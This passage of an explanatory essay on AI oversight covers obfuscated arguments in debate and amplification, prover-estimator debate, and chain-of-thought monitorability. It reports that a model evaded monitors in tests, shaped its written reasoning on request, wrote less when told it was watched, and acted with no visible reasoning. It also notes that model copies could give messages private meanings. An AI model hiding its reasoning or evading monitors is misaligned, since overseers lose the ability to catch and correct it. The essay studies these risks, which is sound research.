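2. Defend each of these claims with a new statement. To defend "A", pick a statement B that also has about a 50% chance of being true, and claim both "B implies A" and "if B implies A, then A". If A is true, both new claims are true. If A is false, exactly one is false: the first if B is true, the second if B is false. Defend "A implies F" in the same way with another statement, C. There are now four claims, and again exactly one is false.
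3. Repeat. Each round doubles the number of claims and leaves one of them false.

After 20 rounds there are 1,048,576 claims. Someone who picks one at random has about a one in a million chance of picking the false one.

In amplification, this can happen without anyone trying to deceive. When a reader asked how the problem applied there, Barnes replied that the equivalent is a decomposition containing questions that the model can't answer. People can't always tell such a tree of questions from a good one without expanding all of it. A model that learns from people's ratings how to split questions could produce these trees by accident, since a tree of plausible steps gets good ratings whether or not its conclusion is true. For example, a forecast of passenger numbers might rest on 200 assumptions about fares, housing and commuting habits that all seem reasonable to a reader, even though one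 is badly wrong.

The model may even have the knowledge to reject the conclusion and still be unable to find the bad step. Barnes and Christiano point out that an expert's confidence often rests on concepts and experience that don't match the structure of any argument a layperson could check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) describes a related difficulty, in which a computation that is short in terms an AI system can judge may be far too long to write out in terms a person can judge. Learned decomposition is more efficient than human decomposition because it can use the short version, but this also makes it hard for people to follow.

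### What spot checks can find

People who cannot read a whole tree can still read a sample of it. If a fraction p of the nodes are bad and people check n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one bad node is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Share of nodes that are bad | Chance that 300 checks find one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 95% | about 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 26% | about 3,000 |
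| 1 in 10,000 | 3% | about 30,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.03% | about 3 million |

Spot checks are therefore good at finding common faults. If 3% of a system's subquestions have drifted into a form that people don't recognise, 300 checks will almost certainly find one, and the checks can be spread across many trees. The same 300 checks are nearly useless for the tree from the logic recipe, where a single false claim among a million ruins the conclusion.

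The table's figures hold only if people recognise every bad node they see. If they recognise only half of them, 300 checks find a bad node 78% of the time when one node in 100 is bad. False alarms matter more when bad nodes are rare. If people wrongly reject 1% of sound nodes in a tree where one node in a million is bad, they will raise about 10,000 false alarms for every real one. Ought's participants often disagreed about whether a step was valid, even in very short arguments, so the false alarm rate may be higher than 1%.

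A model trained to imitate human checkers could read every node. Barnes and Christiano note that if there is enough computation for this, the debaters might as well write out their whole arguments and let the model search them for flaws. The result is then only as good as the imitation. If the model always misses the same kind of flaw, training another system on its verdicts can teach that system to produce the flaw more often.

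The effect of a missed flaw depends on how the tree combines its answers. If a conclusion rests on 1,000 separate pieces of evidence and would still hold without 200 of them, one bad piece does no harm. The conclusion is wrong only if bad pieces are common, in which case a sample will find some. If the conclusion needs all 1,000 steps to be right, a single bad step breaks the argument, and a sample will probably miss it. Barnes and Christiano therefore concluded that people can trust an argument when it is small enough to search or when it would take many flaws to make it wrong. They believed that many important decisions have no argument of either kind.

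### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, try to reward honest answers without requiring anyone to find the flaw. In earlier forms of debate, one system split the claim and its opponent had to pick out the false part. In their version, a "prover" splits the claim and an "estimator" only states how likely each part is to be true:

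1. The prover says whether the original claim is true, and the estimator gives a probability that it is.
2. The prover says whether the estimator's latest probability is too high, too low or about right, then splits the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims. A program works out what these imply about the larger claim. If the earlier probability was wrong in the direction the prover named, the prover gains points, and if it was wrong in the other direction, the prover loses points. The estimator's score is the opposite of the prover's.
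4. The prover picks one subclaim, and the process repeats. Later rounds are worth more points.
5. At the last level, human judgement decides the remaining claim.

Suppose a dishonest prover offers ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither system can tell which. The estimator can give each subclaim a 10% chance of being false. The prover has to pick one, which will probably be true, so the estimator's figure is off by only 0.1. If the prover does the same at the next level, the error falls to 0.01. The prover gains almost nothing by hiding the flaw from the estimator, because the prover can't find it either.

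An honest prover wins if it can answer every subclaim it raises and the method of combining answers is stable. A method is stable with constant ρ if, whenever each subanswer has at most a small probability ε of being wrong, the combined answer has at most a probability ρε of changing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of published studies found effective. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so ρ is 4.

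The usefulness of prover-estimator debate depends on ρ. If debaters choose subclaims at random in a tree with q branches at each node and d levels, training has to run about qᵈ debates before one exposes a flaw. Prover-estimator debate needs about ρᵈ. With ten branches, six levels and a ρ of 4, that is roughly 4,000 debates instead of a million, ignoring constant factors. But when a claim needs all of its q subclaims to be true, ρ equals q, which is 10 in this example, and prover-estimator debate needs as many debates as random selection.

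To achieve this saving, the proof allows the estimator an amount of computation that includes a factor of 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims. That factor is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten. The bound may be pessimistic, but the claim that the two systems need comparable computation holds only when each claim is split into a few subclaims.

If a prover can find only unstable arguments, the method rejects them even when they are correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as the safer error, but it means that the method does not recover the honest arguments Barnes and Christiano were trying to save. Barnes replied to *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen and Irving's shorter account of the work. She praised the mathematics but said that it does not solve her original examples and should not much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a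 problem. She also suggested that the honest debaters in her experiments might have done better with several independent lines of evidence. This would make an argument more stable, and Brown-Cohen and Irving prove that enough independent evidence always yields a stable version.

In the same discussion, Irving also said that the estimator must know roughly what the prover knows, as when both are copies of one model, because a stronger prover could hide things from it. Charlie Steiner asked what happens if human judges share a bias, such as finding cheerful claims more probable, and Irving agreed that this could break the method. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines how a developer might argue that a system trained this way is safe. That argument also depends on stability and good human input.

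The method suits learned decomposition in one respect, because a prover that loses whenever its splits are unstable has an incentive to learn stable ones. People would judge only the claims at the lowest level and rely on the scoring for the rest, so they would not have to understand the tree or the reason for each split. This would give them grounds to expect correct answers on average, but little insight into any particular answer. That may be enough to decide whether to trust a system, but it would be of little help in repairing one. The results are purely theoretical so far, and the paper leaves training experiments to future work.

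### What training on results does to the written steps

Experiments with language models give some idea of what happens to readable steps when training rewards only the final answer. *Solving Math Word Problems with Process-based and Outcome-based Feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared training on final answers with training on judgements of the steps, using the GSM8K school mathematics problems. Models trained only on final answers got about as many answers right and needed less human labelling. But to get correct steps, the researchers had to use human judgements of the steps or a reward model that imitated them. The previous best system had made a reasoning error in 14.0% of the solutions where it reached the right answer. The researchers reduced this to 3.4%, and reduced the share of wrong final answers from 16.8% to 12.7%.

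An error rate of 14.0% means that about one in seven right answers came with faulty reasoning. Someone who checked only the answers would have missed all of these cases.

More recent experiments with chess measured the effect more directly. They tested a method called verifiable process supervision, which works as follows:

1. The researchers train a language model on examples to write its reasoning in a fixed structure, so that a program can pick out each intermediate claim, such as a side's chance of winning.
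2. A chess engine checks these claims.
3. Reinforcement learning rewards both a good move and correct intermediate claims. It gives more weight to whichever kind of claim still has the largest errors.

Rewarding only the move led the model to choose better moves but made its reasoning much worse. The error in its estimates of who would win rose by up to 112%, and a measure of the consistency of its claims fell by up to 69%. With verifiable process supervision, the moves stayed as good, the estimation error fell by up to 30%, and the claims became almost fully consistent. On mathematics problems, rewarding only the answer again improved accuracy but made the arithmetic in individual steps less reliable.

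The steps in the chess experiment stayed readable rather than turning into a private code. A reader could still understand a sentence giving White a 70% chance of winning, but the figure was more likely to be wrong and to have little to do with the chosen move. The equivalent in learned decomposition is a tree of subquestions that people can follow easily but that no longer explains the answer. Sorting new subquestions by whether people can see their purpose, as proposed, would not detect this kind of change.

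The largest body of evidence concerns the chain of thought, the text that many language models write before they answer. Developers read it, or have another model read it, to catch bad behaviour early. In mid-2025, researchers including OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki described this monitoring as valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* (2026). Later that year, other work defined "monitorability" as how well an overseer can identify particular features of a model's actions, such as whether they will cause harm.

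OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it released in September 2026, support the warning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers tests in which the model behaves as it normally would and tests in which researchers push it to evade the monitor. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* (2026), the card reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability, with Astra less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most output lengths. A passage quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor* explains that a decrease in these tests means the chain of thought contains less incriminating information when the model misbehaves.

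Another test measured how well a model can change its written reasoning on request. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* (2026) gives the results for chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, from a set of more than 13,000 tasks:

| Model | Followed instructions to modify its reasoning |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

OpenAI wants this figure to be low because text that a model can shape at will is weaker evidence of how it reached its answer. In some cases, Astra also wrote much less when researchers told it that a monitor was reading. Some of its successful simulated attacks contained only tool commands and no written reasoning.

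OpenAI's *Safety Overview* of the model is somewhat reassuring. The findings about evasion come largely from tests in which researchers told Astra to evade the monitor. OpenAI found no sign of reasoning hidden inside innocent-looking text, and Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions overall. So a model can behave better on average and still give its overseers less to read when it misbehaves. According to thezvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reports that the later GPT-6.2 Astra is even better at evading monitors in some tests.

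These results don't isolate the effect of training on outcomes, because Astra differs from earlier models in many ways. Press reports say it uses a "looped" architecture, which passes the network's internal state through the same layers several times before writing anything. Experts quoted in Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) worried less about Astra than about other companies extending the technique until people could no longer see any of a model's reasoning.

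Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, tried to separate the causes at OpenAI. They measured how well a model reasons without writing anything and how well it controls what it writes, since both abilities should make monitoring harder. Models that had learned to predict text better reasoned better without writing, as did models with certain changes to their architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on text produced by other models could increase control over the writing. They call both measures imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, but they expect models to become harder to monitor as they grow more intelligent. The reinforcement learning result comes closer than any other evidence from large models to implicating reinforcement learning, but it concerns a model's control over its text, not the quality of its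 steps.

### A chain of thought is not a task tree

A chain of thought is only a partial proxy for a tree of subquestions. A model can ignore its own written reasoning, but a separate call may have only the message it receives to work from. Astra could carry out a simulated attack without writing any reasoning, but a coordinator that has to delegate the same attack must write something in its messages.

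A tree is also easier to check in pieces. A reader can judge one subquestion and its answer without reading the rest, whereas a sentence in the middle of a chain may depend on everything before it. For these reasons, monitorability would probably decline less in a tree where each call receives only its own question than it does in a chain.

Other parts of the evidence do carry over. Training on results can change what the messages mean, particularly when copies of the same model write and read them. "Assess the running costs" might come to mean "assess the running costs apart from maintenance" if that made transit designs score better. Every copy would use the phrase in this new sense, which a person reading it would miss. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say they have not solved a similar problem, in which debaters could hide information in their subclaims. Restricting what each call may see limits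 how much a message can carry, but a short message can still have a private meaning.

Distillation creates a further difficulty because it is meant to improve a model's ability to reason without written steps. Pachocki and colleagues treat this ability as a sign that a model will be harder to monitor. As iterated amplification works better, X can answer larger questions without writing out any steps. People can have H′ and X write out a new tree for such a question, but X may not have reached its answer the way the tree shows.

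### Rewarding steps that people can follow

An obvious remedy is to make legibility part of the goal. If L is 1 when readers can follow the subquestions and 0 when they can't, designers could train the choice of subquestions to

maximise E[S(Q, A) + λ·L]

where S is the score for the final answer and λ sets how much legibility counts. Take the three ways of splitting the permutation problem from the earlier illustration. Halving the exponent gave the right answer 85% of the time, asking about cycles 90%, and a string of symbols that nobody could interpret 91%. With λ at 0.02, the cycle question wins by 0.92 to 0.91. Legibility costs one percentage point of accuracy, while keeping to the fixed halving rule would cost six. On these invented numbers, a learned decomposition that people can follow is a good bargain.

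The trade-off gets worse as opaque methods improve. If the string of symbols reached 99%, a λ of 0.02 would be too small to stop training from favouring it. Designers could raise λ above 0.09 or forbid subquestions that readers can't follow, but either choice would give up nine points. They also have to choose λ without knowing how good the best opaque method is. The loss might be smaller on unfamiliar problems, because an uninterpretable string may depend on a pattern that holds only in the training data.

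The measured drawbacks of legibility have been small so far. Training on steps did not reduce accuracy in the chess experiment, and it left the share of wrong answers about the same in the comparison by Uesato and colleagues. The drawback in that comparison was mostly the human labour required, and in chess it was the work of building a structure that an engine could check. But both experiments used steps with a known right answer. No engine can check whether a subquestion about the burden of a new tunnel on its neighbours was the right one to ask, so these results don't show how large the drawbacks would be on the tasks that amplification is meant for.

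Readers' ratings can also reward steps that are clear but false, or clear but had no influence on the answer. Training on such ratings might produce fluent, unreliable steps like those in the chess experiment, or an obfuscated argument in which every step reads well. A reward for legibility therefore also needs some check on content.

Designers could ask readers to predict what the system will do instead of asking them to rate its explanations. Suppose the system explains that it asks about cycles when the exponent is large. A reader who has seen this explanation should be able to predict that the system will go back to halving for σ³(a), and a designer can run that case to check. If readers predict no better with the explanations than without them, the explanations do not give the real reasons, however clear they sound. This tests whether people understand the reason for a step, which matters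 most for repairing a system. People can run the test without knowing the right answer, but they have to choose cases in which different reasons would lead to different subquestions.

Which subquestions pass also depends on how much help the readers have. Unaided people would reject many useful ones. Someone who had never heard of a cycle, for example, might reject the question about its length. Readers who can consult X will accept more of them, because X can explain what a cycle is. But if X trains alongside the system that chooses the subquestions, it may also learn to make strange subquestions sound reasonable. A designer could guard against this by giving some readers an older copy of X, or no help, and watching whether their verdicts move away from those of readers who use the current copy.
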